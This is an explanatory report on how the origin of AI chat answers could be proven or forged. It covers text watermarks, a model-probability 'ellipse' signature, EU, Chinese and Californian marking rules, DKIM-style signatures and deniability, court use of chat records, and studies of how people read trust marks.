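Bileve still traced 99.8% of the texts in one collection and 99.9% in another to the model after 10% of the tokens were changed, with no false positives. The test used OPT-1.3B, which is far weaker than a current assistant. Bileve's output was worse than the ordinary watermark's on a standard measure of how predictable text is, because a word with the right bit isn't always the best word. GPT-4 Turbo gave both methods the same low average quality score of 16.

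The fourth case matters most to someone trying to prove a quotation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The detector doesn't show which words changed, so the brother couldn't tell a corrected typo from a new dose. It also needs the random sequence, and if that is public, a forger can choose words that match it and make his own text look like an altered answer from the model. The test compares the text with only 100 other random sequences, so the strongest result it can give is 1 in 101. A provider could easily run more comparisons, but that wouldn't stop someone from forging a match to a public sequence.

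A valid Bileve signature is much stronger evidence, but small word swaps may still go undetected. In a demonstration, Zhou and colleagues detected swapped words by dividing a text into five parts and finding one that matched badly, but this method might miss a single altered number. The signature also needs 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, so most short answers have no room for it.

### A signature in the model's probabilities

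Some evidence of origin exists without anyone adding it. Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) showed that these probabilities lie on a surface specific to the model.

Near the end of its calculation, a language model scales its internal numbers to a fixed length. Suppose there are only two, and they become 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 1. All such pairs lie on a circle. The last layer then multiplies them by fixed weights, say 3 and 2, which gives 1.8 and 1.6. This multiplication stretches the circle into an ellipse. Someone who knows the weights can divide by them and check that the squares add up to 1 again. If another model has the weights 2 and 1, the same check gives 0.9² + 1.6² = 3.37, so the output didn't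 come from that model. Real models do this with thousands of numbers, and the last layer also rotates and shifts the result. The checker can recover the values from the logarithms of the model's output probabilities.

The team tested four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They measured the distance from each output to every model's ellipse. The ellipse of the model that produced the output was always closest, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the last version saved before it. One token's list of probabilities is enough, and the checker needs neither the question nor the whole model.

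An attacker would have to work out a closed model's ellipse before forging its signature. Determining an ellipse takes five points in two dimensions and *d*(*d* + 3)/2 points in *d* dimensions, which is 8,394,752 for a model the size of Llama 3 8B. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting the data would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 (the smallest model on sale), $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices.

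The attacker would then have to fit an ellipse to the data. With the best known methods, doubling *d* makes this take 64 times as long. The team timed it for up to 256 dimensions and extrapolated to thousands of years for a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 processors, though they warn against taking that number too seriously. The difficulty also grows far more slowly than that of breaking a real digital signature, and nobody has proved that no faster method exists.

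A forger may not need the ellipse. He could save many genuine lists of probabilities from the model and arrange them so that the most likely tokens spell a sentence the model never wrote. Every list would pass the check. Finlayson and colleagues suggest comparing the lists with a database of everything the provider has sent, or checking each list for traces of the text before it. Both would help, but the first would again require the provider to keep complete records.

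As with TLS, whoever can check the signature also has the secret needed to forge it. The team therefore imagines a law requiring providers to give their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied sending it, the third party could test the user's record.

This method can't be used for nearly all quotations, because it requires a record of the model's token probabilities. "Take 2 tablets a day" contains the tokens that the model chose but none of the probabilities. A full list for one token has about 100,000 numbers, or some 400 kilobytes at four bytes each. Chat windows don't show these lists, and in 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider whose API revealed them, for a few models and through workarounds.

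### Fingerprints from behaviour

A model fingerprint can instead use what the model writes. The reseller audit, for example, used answers to set questions. Some developers train a model to give an unusual reply to a secret question so that they can later recognize a copy. Both methods require the checker to question the model, so they can identify the model behind a service but not the source of a paragraph already pasted into an email.

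Other methods use only the text, either by running a classifier trained on samples from different models or by looking for typical phrases. Anthropic says that AI models overuse the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". Checking for these habits doesn't require the provider's cooperation, but people can pick them up, and a forger can ask another model to imitate them.

| Method | What the checker needs | Use on a pasted answer | How someone could fake it |
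|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical watermark | The key or the provider's detector | Yes, if it is long enough | Learn the pattern, or edit a marked text |
| Writing habits | Samples from the likely models | Only as a rough guide | Imitate the style |
| Answers to set questions | Access to the running model | No | Pass the questions on to the real model |
| Ellipse signature | The full probabilities and the last layer's weights | No | Work out the ellipse, or rearrange old probabilities |

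Finlayson and colleagues' comparison lists text watermarks as resistant to forgery, but the results of *DITTO* and *RLSpoofer* contradict this. The ellipse does resist forgery, as far as anyone knows, but the patient's brother can't use it because he has only the words. The two methods that work on words alone are the easiest to forge.

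## Laws that require AI text to be marked

EU law is part of the reason the large providers started marking text. Anthropic cited it when announcing Claude's watermark, and OpenAI is introducing its own mark in the EU first. The law requires a mark that lets software recognise text as AI-generated. The mark doesn't have to name the assistant, so it may not give the patient's brother the proof he needs. *AI Act* (Jonniaux, 2026) told French readers on December 1 that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to "sign" everything they produced from the next day, but the law doesn't require a signature on a chat answer.

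These laws are meant to protect people who might mistake a machine's words for a person's. They don't cover fake quotations that a person writes and attributes to an AI. A forger who types "Take 5 tablets a day" under Claude's name, for example, hasn't used AI, so a duty to mark AI output doesn't apply to him.

### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect that an AI produced or altered the content. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible.

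The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which text the EU's marking requirement covers. The Commission approved their content on July 20 but put off formal adoption until translations were ready. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the law.

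| Output | Does it need a mark under the guidelines? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary long answer | Yes |
| A summary, or a rewrite that changes style and meaning | Yes |
| A translation | No |
| Corrected spelling and grammar | No |
| Program code, including its comments | No |
| A single word or an image caption | No |
| Messages between programs that nobody reads | No |

Some internal industrial uses are also exempt, as are systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. Anthropic watermarks Claude's translations even though the guidelines don't require it.

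The guidelines mention cryptographic proofs of provenance as one way to comply, but providers don't have to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed. A company that offers a chatbot under its own name may also rely on the underlying model's maker to mark the text. A health app built on Claude could therefore comply by leaving Anthropic's watermark in place. The mark would then point to Anthropic, even though a patient got her answer from the app.

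The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. A late amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market until December 2, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment came into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline. Providers don't have to mark text from before August 2. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies pay the lower of the two. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the €35 million figure also mentioned in discussions of the act is the maximum for banned uses, such as AI tools that undress people in photographs.

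Article 50(4) also requires organisations that use AI to write about matters of public interest to tell readers that an AI generated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The label doesn't have to say which AI. The duty doesn't cover purely personal use, so a user who posts a doctored answer on her own account is normally outside this rule too.

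### What the code of practice adds

Providers can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (chairs Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on June 10. The European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance and counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. The code distinguishes two kinds of text.

Containerised text, which sits inside a file format such as PDF, Word or HTML, needs both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text, which is a bare string of characters such as the text in a chat, needs only the watermark because, according to the code, it "cannot transport metadata". Six months earlier, C2PA had published a method for attaching metadata to such text with invisible characters, which Unicode's experts object to, but providers can comply with the code without using it.

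The code doesn't require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A provider can therefore follow the code and still leave an answer such as "Take 2 tablets a day" unmarked.

For longer answers and exported files, the code makes some of the things that would help to prove origin compulsory and leaves others to the provider:

| What would help to prove origin | Status in the code |
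|---|---|
| Signature on the metadata of an exported file | Required |
| Timestamp on that metadata | Required if the system knows the time |
| Names of the company and the assistant | Encouraged |
| Model and version | Optional |
| Log of past answers | Optional |
| Log of users' questions | No general duty |
| Tool that detects the provider's own marks | Required, but access may be limited for chat text |

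"Encouraged" has no legal force here. Bontcheva and colleagues define it as purely voluntary, and reserve "will" for measures that signatories must carry out.

According to Mondaq's summary, the first draft of the code let providers rely on logs or fingerprints where neither metadata nor watermarks worked reliably, such as in text, so that people could later check whether content came from a particular AI system. In the final code, logs can only supplement other methods. Providers that keep logs must record only the assistant's output and let users control what the logs store and for how long. These limits protect privacy, but they also mean that the logs can't show what the user asked.

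The detectors are more promising, because each signatory must provide a free tool that checks whether content came from its own system. A positive result therefore points to a particular provider even if the mark contains no name. But checking free-form text for a watermark can give misleading results, and the code lets providers restrict the detector for such watermarks to verified experts, such as journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators. The patient's brother would then have to ask one of them to run the check.

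A reader who doesn't know which assistant might have written a text might have to try every company's detector. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make this easier. They can adopt a common way of sending a text to the right detectors, build a shared detector, or add a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use. A signpost would in effect name a source, but a forger might be able to copy it because anyone can read it, so the reader would still need the detector's result.

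The Commission eventually wants a detector that anyone can run on their own device. With most current text watermarks, anyone who can run the detector can also forge the mark. A public detector would therefore need something like Bileve's signature, which is still a laboratory method.

The code's testing rules address false attribution: signatories must assess whether someone could copy or alter a mark to misrepresent where content came from. However, the code sets no minimum standard for passing this assessment, and it requires marks to be robust only as far as technically feasible.

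Detectors must also keep working for old content. A provider that replaces its detector must ensure that the new version recognises earlier marks, and a provider that permanently closes its detector must give it to the authorities. These rules are better for someone with a two-year-old answer than Sharif's signing scheme, which soon drops retired keys from its public list.

### Whether plain text should be exempt

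Some engineers think the duty shouldn't apply to plain text. Constable and Hadley wrote in January that people who work on Unicode might read Article 50 as referring to structured formats such as PDF and HTML. They worried that regulators might not share that assumption and would expect metadata even in a .txt file. They also reported that Microsoft would use the talks on the code to argue for excluding plain text.

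There is a good technical case for exempting plain text from metadata requirements, because of the problems with C2PA's invisible characters. That case doesn't extend to watermarks, which don't need those characters. The main argument against an exemption is that chat answers are plain text once someone copies them, so a law that covered only files would miss much of the AI text that people read.

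The final rules cover plain text, because the Commission defines text as characters or numbers that humans can read and interpret, whatever the file format. As a compromise, the code drops the metadata requirement for free-form text and exempts short passages from watermarking. A full exemption for text would make it harder to tell whether an essay or a news article came from an AI. It would matter less to someone checking a quotation, because a watermark can't confirm the exact words.

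### China requires the provider's name

China's rules come closer to requiring attribution. Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires providers to put their name or code and a content number in the metadata of every generated file. The article encourages watermarks but does not require them. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, the measures took effect on September 1, 2025, along with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard that prescribes how to embed the metadata in different file formats.

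According to Inside Privacy, chatbot text that could mislead the public must carry a visible label at its beginning, middle or end, and the label must also appear in any file the user saves. The label identifies the text as AI-written, but a user can delete it when pasting the answer elsewhere, and a forger can add the same label to an invented answer.

The name in a file's metadata is also weaker evidence than a signature. Article 5 doesn't require providers to sign it, so anyone with a metadata editor could enter a well-known company's name. Article 10 forbids people to forge or alter labels maliciously, which may deter some forgers but doesn't help a reader recognise a forged label. China's cybersecurity standards committee has issued guides that may make forgery harder. The guides listed in MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) include protocols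 for protecting metadata and a framework for detection.

The standard's definition of a provider, in a translation by Geopolitechs, includes those who offer generation services to the public through programmable interfaces. A file from an app could therefore name the app's operator rather than the company that made the model.

The content number could be more useful than the name. If the provider kept the answer under that number and let readers look it up, the brother could compare the stored text with the file he received and see that someone had changed "2 tablets" to "5 tablets". Article 5 requires the number but not a public lookup.

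### California leaves text out

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026. For the media it covers, the act requires more information about the source than the EU code does. Providers with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure of their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as this is feasible and reasonable. They must also offer a free public detector. The same rule for text would give readers much of what they need to identify an assistant, though the disclosure would still have to stay with the text when it is copied.

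### What proof could come from compliance

The EU's signed metadata could prove where an answer came from, although the law doesn't require such proof. A signature identifies the signer even if the metadata doesn't name the company. IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata, and a C2PA manifest also has a hard binding to the content. If Example AI let the patient download her answer as a PDF and signed the manifest with its own certificate, her brother could check that the company had signed those exact words.

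This depends on choices that the code leaves to the provider. Example AI could use an outside marking service, whose certificate might appear instead of Example AI's. It could also leave the question out of the PDF. If the assistant will turn any text into a PDF, a user could ask it to export "Take 5 tablets a day" and get a valid signature on her own words. To prevent this, the metadata would have to distinguish the model's text from the user's, which the code doesn't require.

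The detector is another possible source of proof. Under the code, anyone who runs a check must be able to download a digitally signed result that contains at least a hash of the submitted text, an address or other identifier for the detector, and the time. A fact-checker could publish this result with a long quotation, and readers could verify that the provider's detector had examined exactly that text.

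But the signed result could make a forgery more credible. If a forger changed "2 tablets" to "5 tablets" in a long watermarked answer, the detector would still find the watermark. The result would then contain the hash of the altered text, and readers could easily take it as the provider's confirmation of the false dose. To prevent this, the provider would have to state in the result that a watermark shows where most of the wording came from and doesn't authenticate each word.

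Routine marking could also help a provider dispute a fake quotation. Suppose someone invents a 400-token psychology passage and presents it as an exact quotation from ChatGPT. At the rates OpenAI reported, its detector would find no mark in the fake 99% of the time, but would miss the mark in a genuine quotation only about 5% of the time, so a negative result is about 20 times as likely for the fake.

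A missing mark would be good evidence that an answer is fake, but only if the provider marks every answer the forger could claim to be quoting. OpenAI announced its mark for ChatGPT in the EU, so a forger could say that the answer came from an account in the United States. Claude's watermark applies worldwide, which makes this excuse harder. In either case, the forger can avoid the test by keeping the fake under 200 tokens. The fake GPT-4o error message of June 2024 was a few lines long.

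## Proof that anyone can check and the privacy it costs

Anyone with the public key can check a digital signature, while only the provider and the experts it approves can test most watermarks. A signature is therefore a transferable proof, which its holder can pass on to convince people who had no part in the conversation. The patient can use it to convince her brother, but someone who copied her chats without permission could just as easily use it to convince others that the assistant's answers were real.

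Suppose a woman asks Example AI about an addiction, and a former partner copies the chat from her laptop and posts it. If the company doesn't sign chats, she can say that he typed it himself, and he would struggle to show otherwise. She has deniability, meaning that no one can prove to outsiders that a particular person or service produced a message. She loses it if the company signs every chat, because any stranger can then confirm that the exchange took place.

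She could still say that someone else had used her account, because the signature doesn't show who typed the question. She couldn't say this as easily in VCT, where the user's own key also signs the record. A thief who controls her account, rather than just holding a copy of her chats, can type incriminating questions himself and get valid signatures on the answers. If the signature covers the date, he can't make those chats appear to be from before he broke in.

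### Guessing a hashed question

How much a signature reveals depends on what it covers. Suppose the patient asked, "How much methadone?", and the assistant answered, "Take 2 tablets a day". The question is far more sensitive than the answer because it names methadone, which doctors prescribe for opioid addiction.

If Example AI signs only the answer, the hash is 17 and the signature is 8, as before. A stranger who finds the signed answer learns only that the assistant told somebody to take two tablets of something. This protects the user's privacy but makes the proof weak, because her brother can't tell which medicine the answer was about.

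The company could instead sign a hash of the question together with the answer. The question's letters add up to 176, which leaves 11 after division by 33. Joining the two hashes by the usual doubling rule gives 2 × 11 + 17 = 39, which leaves 6. The signature is

6⁷ = 279,936, which leaves 30.

Her brother, who knows the question, can now check both halves. Anyone else is supposed to see only the number 11. But a curious stranger can hash a list of likely questions and look for a match:

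| Guess | Sum of letters | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen? | 197 | 32 |
| How much metformin? | 204 | 6 |
| How much lithium? | 183 | 18 |
| How much methadone? | 176 | 11 |

Many other questions would also give 11 with the toy hash, but a match with SHA-256 is practically conclusive. Although nobody can run the function backwards, a guesser can hash possible questions until one matches. Twenty thousand drug names in 50 phrasings make a million questions, which a laptop can hash in about a second.

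The usual defence is a salt, a random value that the software adds to the question before hashing it. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the stranger would have to try them all for every question on his list. The patient's device keeps the salt and reveals it only when she wants to prove what she asked. The nonce in AEX would work as a salt only if it stayed private.

Salting can't hide a question that the answer repeats, and assistants often repeat the question ("The usual starting dose of methadone is ..."). Guan also warns that receipts for rewritten text can reveal which intermediaries took part. A receipt from an addiction clinic's app would reveal the subject by itself. Someone who copies the whole chat gets both the question and the salt, so salting no longer protects the patient.

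### How a spam filter came to authenticate leaks

Email gained publicly checkable proof, and lost some privacy, by accident. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender's mail server signs each outgoing message and publishes its public key in DNS. The receiving server uses the key to check that the message came from that domain and that nobody changed it on the way. The designers wanted to stop spam and forged senders, so the signature only needed to work for a few hours. But it stays in the mailbox with the message, and anyone who has both the message and the public key can still check it.

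*KeyForge*, by Specter, Park and Green, describes how WikiLeaks used DKIM signatures in 2016 to authenticate emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. Readers could check the messages against Google's and Microsoft's keys without having to trust WikiLeaks. Journalists now routinely verify leaks this way. Jon Callas, who co-wrote the DKIM standard, has called this effect an unintended design flaw.

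Changing the keys doesn't stop people from checking old emails, because others save the old keys. *The DKIM Public Key Archive* describes a project that has collected a million so far. It notes that Gmail's key is usually labeled 20230601, for June 1, 2023, the date Google last changed it.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and one of KeyForge's designers, has proposed a simple remedy: Google should change its signing key every few weeks and then publish the old private key. In the toy example, the company would retire the 7 and post it on its website. Anyone could then sign "Take 5 tablets a day", whose hash is 20:

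20⁷ = 1,280,000,000, which leaves 26.

The forged signature passes the check, since 26³ = 17,576, which leaves a remainder of 20. Once anyone can forge a signature this way, an old genuine one proves nothing either. Mail servers no longer need the old signature, because they checked the message when it arrived. In 2023, diziet (*DKIM*) released a free tool for people who run their own mail servers. It automatically changes the keys and publishes the old ones.

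Critics object that a thief who reads a mailbox as mail comes in can publish the messages before the key is released, or get a trusted timestamp on each one. Green accepts this but considers it a rarer danger than a break-in that yields years of old mail. Other critics value DKIM's accidental proof that an email is real, because it lets the public check leaked messages from politicians and helps companies investigate misconduct. They add that nobody has shown that DKIM made email theft more common. Green answers that people who want provable email can sign it deliberately, and that customers never asked for it as a default.

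For chats there is also a cost to honest users, who could no longer prove an answer from two years ago.

Another objection is that a blackmailer could sign an invented message with a published key, and people who saw the words "valid signature" might not know that the key was public. This is easier to handle for an assistant than for email, because the provider's own checking page could show that the key had expired.

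### Designs that limit who can be convinced

Cryptographers have other ways to let only some people check a message. Suppose a thief copied the patient's saved chats, including any signatures, two years ago. The table shows what the thief could prove to the public with his copy and what the patient could prove to a court with hers.

| Design | Thief, to the public | User, to a court |
|---|---|---|
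| Permanent signature on every answer | The whole chat | The whole chat |
| Signature on request | Only answers she had asked the company to sign | Those answers, and any others still in her account |
| Signature that expires | Nothing, unless someone got a timestamp in time | Nothing, unless someone got a timestamp in time |
| Designated-verifier signature | Nothing | Nothing, unless she named the court's expert in advance |
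| Message franking | Nothing | The whole chat, if the provider runs the check |
| Selective disclosure | Any parts he chooses | Any parts she chooses |

Signing on request is the simplest of these. The patient presses a button under an answer, and the company signs only that answer. She has to think of it before the chat disappears, and a thief with her password can press the button too. The company could ask for the password again, wait a day before signing and send her a warning. The company could do little about an employer or relative who tells her to press the button, and once everyone has it, refusing looks suspicious.

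Expiring signatures build Green's idea into the cryptography. Frequent key changes work badly for email, because administrators often edit DNS entries by hand and other servers keep old copies. KeyForge therefore keeps one long-lived public key and uses a different signing key for each short period. The sender later publishes a small piece of data that lets anyone forge signatures for the periods that have ended. Specter and colleagues found that KeyForge signs faster than DKIM with ordinary 2,048-bit keys and needs 42% less bandwidth per message.

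Their other system, TimeForge, replaces the signature with a zero-knowledge proof that either the sender signed this message or the prover holds a timestamp from after the deadline. Before the deadline no such timestamp exists, so the proof shows that the sender signed the message. Afterwards anyone can get one and produce an equally valid proof for a message they made up. With either system, someone has to choose the deadline. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a program to check the proof, but the patient's brother may not read his messages until the next day.

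A designated-verifier signature convinces one chosen person. The patient names her brother, and the signature proves that either Example AI or her brother signed the answer. He knows that he didn't, so he is convinced, but his friends can't rule him out. The shared secret in TLS has the same effect. The brother needs his own key pair, and the patient has to choose him in advance. Specter and colleagues reject the method for email because a sender often doesn't know where a message will end up, and the same is true of an answer that someone posts online.

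Message franking comes from encrypted messaging, where a platform can't read messages but wants to act on reports of abuse. The sender's app gives the platform a commitment to the message, and the platform adds a tag computed with a secret key. If the message is a threat, the recipient can reveal it to the platform. Only the platform can confirm that the tag matches the message, because the check requires its secret key.

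An assistant's provider already sees the text, so it could attach such a tag to every answer. Unlike a search of the logs, the check would work even after the provider had deleted its copy. But everyone else would have to believe the provider, which may be the defendant. The trusted third party that Finlayson and colleagues imagine could also hold the key, but it could then forge tags. An older invention, the undeniable signature, needs no third party. Only the signer can run the check, but it has to prove the result, whether the signature is valid or not. If the signer refuses to run the check, only a court could compel it to.

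With selective disclosure, the company signs a separate salted hash for each field, such as the question, the answer and the date, and the holder reveals only some of them. The patient could show her brother the dose and hide the drug, but he would then not know whether the hidden question was "Repeat after me". A thief with the full copy could also show a damning answer and hide an innocent question, such as "I'm a nurse writing a leaflet. What should it say?"

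### Chat records in court

Courts have so far used chats without any of these tools. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of lighting a fire in Los Angeles on January 1, 2025. The fire smouldered underground and flared up six days later as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), which rests on a federal fire investigator's sworn statement, says that Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT during a 911 call whether you are at fault if a fire starts "because of your cigarettes", and that ChatGPT answered yes, with an explanation.

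The evidence for that exchange was a three-minute screen recording he made on his own iPhone while he called and typed. The investigator concluded that he wanted to create evidence of a more innocent cause. A message to a relative supported a different chat. In November 2024 he told ChatGPT that he had burned his Bible, and he had written the same to the relative in August.

At the first trial, in June 2026, the lead agent described more than 8,000 interactions with ChatGPT, which he said Rinderknecht had used as a "diary". Luciano-Adams reports in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* (2026) that investigators obtained more than 40 search warrants. The judge told jurors that the chats were evidence only of possible motive, state of mind or intent, not of the arson itself. Luciano-Adams mentions no dispute over whether the chats were real. Jurors also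 heard that Rinderknecht cursed at ChatGPT when it told him that the images he wanted were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026).

That jury split 10 to 2 in favour of acquittal. Associated Press' *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* (2026) reports that a second jury convicted him on November 20. Prosecutors showed the screen recording again, but one juror said the strongest evidence was Rinderknecht's own testimony. The news agency quotes his question with "lit", while the investigator's statement has "lift", marked as his typing error. The correction is harmless, but a signature made for the original text would not verify the corrected quotation.

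In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, the families of teenagers who died by suicide used chats as evidence against the chatbot's provider. Xing and colleagues write that the plaintiffs treated the chatbot's output as a central fact and submitted whole conversations to show defects and missing warnings. As in Rinderknecht's case, the evidence that these records were authentic came from devices, logs or admissions. When OpenAI objected in *Raine* that the family had quoted selectively, it took for granted that the quoted messages were real.

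A person outside the conversation has less evidence. In a declaration against OpenAI, Doe (2026) says that a ChatGPT user sent false psychological reports about her to her friends and colleagues. He also sent her a screenshot of his account that listed his conversations. She can swear that she received the screenshot, but not that it shows what was in the account.

### What US evidence rules ask for

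To authenticate a chat in US federal court under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the chat is what the party says it is. A recording on the defendant's phone easily meets that standard.

Rule 902(11) lets a company's records custodian vouch for business records in writing, without appearing in court. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Certification of Business Records*, the custodian states that the information came from someone with knowledge of the matter. Private messages fit this rule poorly. eDiscovery Law's *United States v. Shah* summarises a 2015 decision in which the court refused to accept Gmail messages as Google's business records because the people who wrote them had no business duty to be accurate. Gregory describes the same outcome for Facebook chats, whose contents Facebook did not verify or rely on.

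A user's questions to an assistant look much like those messages, but the company's own system produces the answers. Rule 902(13), which Haried discusses in *Practical Considerations When Using New Evidence Rule 902(13)*, probably suits the answers better. It covers the output of an electronic process that produces an accurate result, if a qualified person certifies the process. For a chat log, an accurate result would be a correct record of what the service sent, even if the medical advice in it was wrong. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which an expert can certify by comparing hashes. A court can therefore already accept a hash as evidence that a copy is faithful, but someone still has to vouch for the original.

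None of these rules was written for AI. In August 2025 the federal rules committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standards for expert witnesses when no expert presents it. On the usual timetable, it couldn't take effect before December 2027. The rule would matter if a party offered "Take 2 tablets a day" to prove the right dose, but probably not if the party offered it only to prove that the assistant had said so. The committee also drafted a rule on deepfakes and held it in reserve. Under that draft, if the opponent showed enough evidence that an item was an AI-made fake, the party offering it would have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. A chat that someone had edited by hand in a browser wouldn't count as an AI-made fake.

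### The case for signing every answer by default

A supporter of default signing could argue as follows:

1. False quotations do harm that signatures could reduce.
2. Users can't predict which answers they will need to prove.
3. A signature costs them no privacy, because the provider has the chat anyway.
4. It protects them from invented chats, which would have no signature.
5. Providers should therefore give every user a publicly checkable signature on every answer.

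The harm is real, though signatures would reduce it only where they survive copying. The point about prediction is the strongest in the argument. A teenager who dies can't go back and press a button to have a chat signed, and his family may need the record. The provider could sign its stored copy later, unless someone has deleted the chat or the provider never kept it.

The claim about privacy is wrong because it matters who can use the proof. Police can already get a great deal from providers. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* mentions the first known federal warrant that made OpenAI search its records by prompt to identify an unknown user. A signed copy, however, convinces strangers without a warrant. Supporters can reply that people believe leaks anyway, which is probably true for an archive of 8,000 chats full of checkable details. A single short chat is much easier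 to fake, so its owner can plausibly deny it unless it is signed. Signatures would therefore do the most harm to the owner of a short chat, which is also the kind a former partner is likely to have.

Signatures would give real but partial protection against invented chats. If every genuine account archive were signed, an unsigned archive would look suspicious. But pasting a paragraph removes its signature even when it is genuine, so an unsigned paragraph wouldn't raise the same suspicion.

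Even if all four premises were true, they would support creating some proof of every answer, not necessarily one that anyone can check. A provider could instead put a franking tag on each answer and add a public signature when the user asks for one. This would help the family that needs a record nobody thought to sign, and a stolen copy would be of little use to a blackmailer. But people who sue a provider would need its cooperation or a court order to check the tag. Public signatures by default are easier to defend for companies that buy answers through an API to review code or contracts, since those records seldom expose anyone's illness or crimes.

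## How people read a mark of authenticity

Most people will see a proof of origin only as a mark displayed by their software. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong dose, and the brother's messaging app shows a green tick and "Verified: Example AI" under "Take 5 tablets a day". The mark is accurate, because Example AI's service did send those words. But if he thinks the tick means the dose is right, he may be worse off than if he had received plain text and asked a pharmacist.

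An objection to authenticity marks can be built on this worry. It has four premises:

1. People notice the mark.
2. They take "from this assistant" to mean "true" or "endorsed by the company".
3. They act on that belief.
4. This does more harm than the fakes that the marks prevent.

No published experiment appears to have measured how a proof of origin on an assistant's answer changes what people believe or do. The closest evidence comes from studies of web browsers, photographs and news headlines.

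### Many people never look

Browsers used to show a company's legal name next to the web address if the site had an extended-validation certificate, which an authority issues only after checking which legal entity owns the site. In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google hid this name from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group had millions of users.

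| On sites with such a certificate | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved credit card details used when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Panel with details about the site opened | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and the team suspects that many of those clicks were accidental or made out of idle curiosity. In a separate survey, the team showed 1,242 people a PayPal or HSBC login page, sometimes with the wrong country, such as Russia or Brazil, beside the company's name. No more than 8% of any group remarked on the country. The field experiment used real sites that gave users no other reason for suspicion, so it doesn't show whether a missing name would matter on a page that already looked odd.

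The padlock, which shows that the connection to a site is encrypted, gets more attention. For *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, also at Google, asked 1,880 American Chrome users to judge an unfamiliar web shop. Of those who saw a padlock, 44% mentioned it when explaining their judgement. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% without it.

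These answers probably overstate how much people notice in daily life, because respondents were asked to think about security. Half chose the padlock when asked where they would click to learn more about the shop. In Thompson and colleagues' field data, people opened the panel behind the padlock on at most 0.25% of page visits.

The premise that people notice the mark therefore holds only for some readers and some marks. A mark that readers ignore can neither mislead them nor protect them from a fake.

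### Genuine, safe and true

People who do notice a mark often read too much into it. At the end of the padlock survey, von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked everyone what the icon meant. Only 11% chose a secure connection alone, 59% chose it along with other meanings, and 30% chose only other meanings. About half thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site, although a fraudulent site can have one too. Among those who had mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Google later announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral symbol, and cited the 11% figure, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

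Twitter's blue tick caused a similar confusion when its meaning changed. The tick originally meant that Twitter had confirmed a well-known account's identity. In November 2022 Twitter began selling the tick for about $8 a month, and someone soon bought one for an account that posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. The paid tick looked the same in the feed as the old one, so people who trusted the old tick had reason to believe the post.

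The most relevant experiment on signed provenance used photographs and videos. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the US and UK an imitation Twitter feed. Each person rated nine posts from 1 to 5 on how much they trusted the image and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They rated the posts again after the team added an icon, modelled on C2PA's design guidelines, that opened the item's editing history.

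| Item | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive lifestyle item combined from several sources | −0.75 | −0.92 |
| Deceptive item on national affairs, also combined | −0.65 | −0.82 |
| Honest item with a normal history | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Honest item with a history marked "incomplete" | −0.53 | −0.45 |
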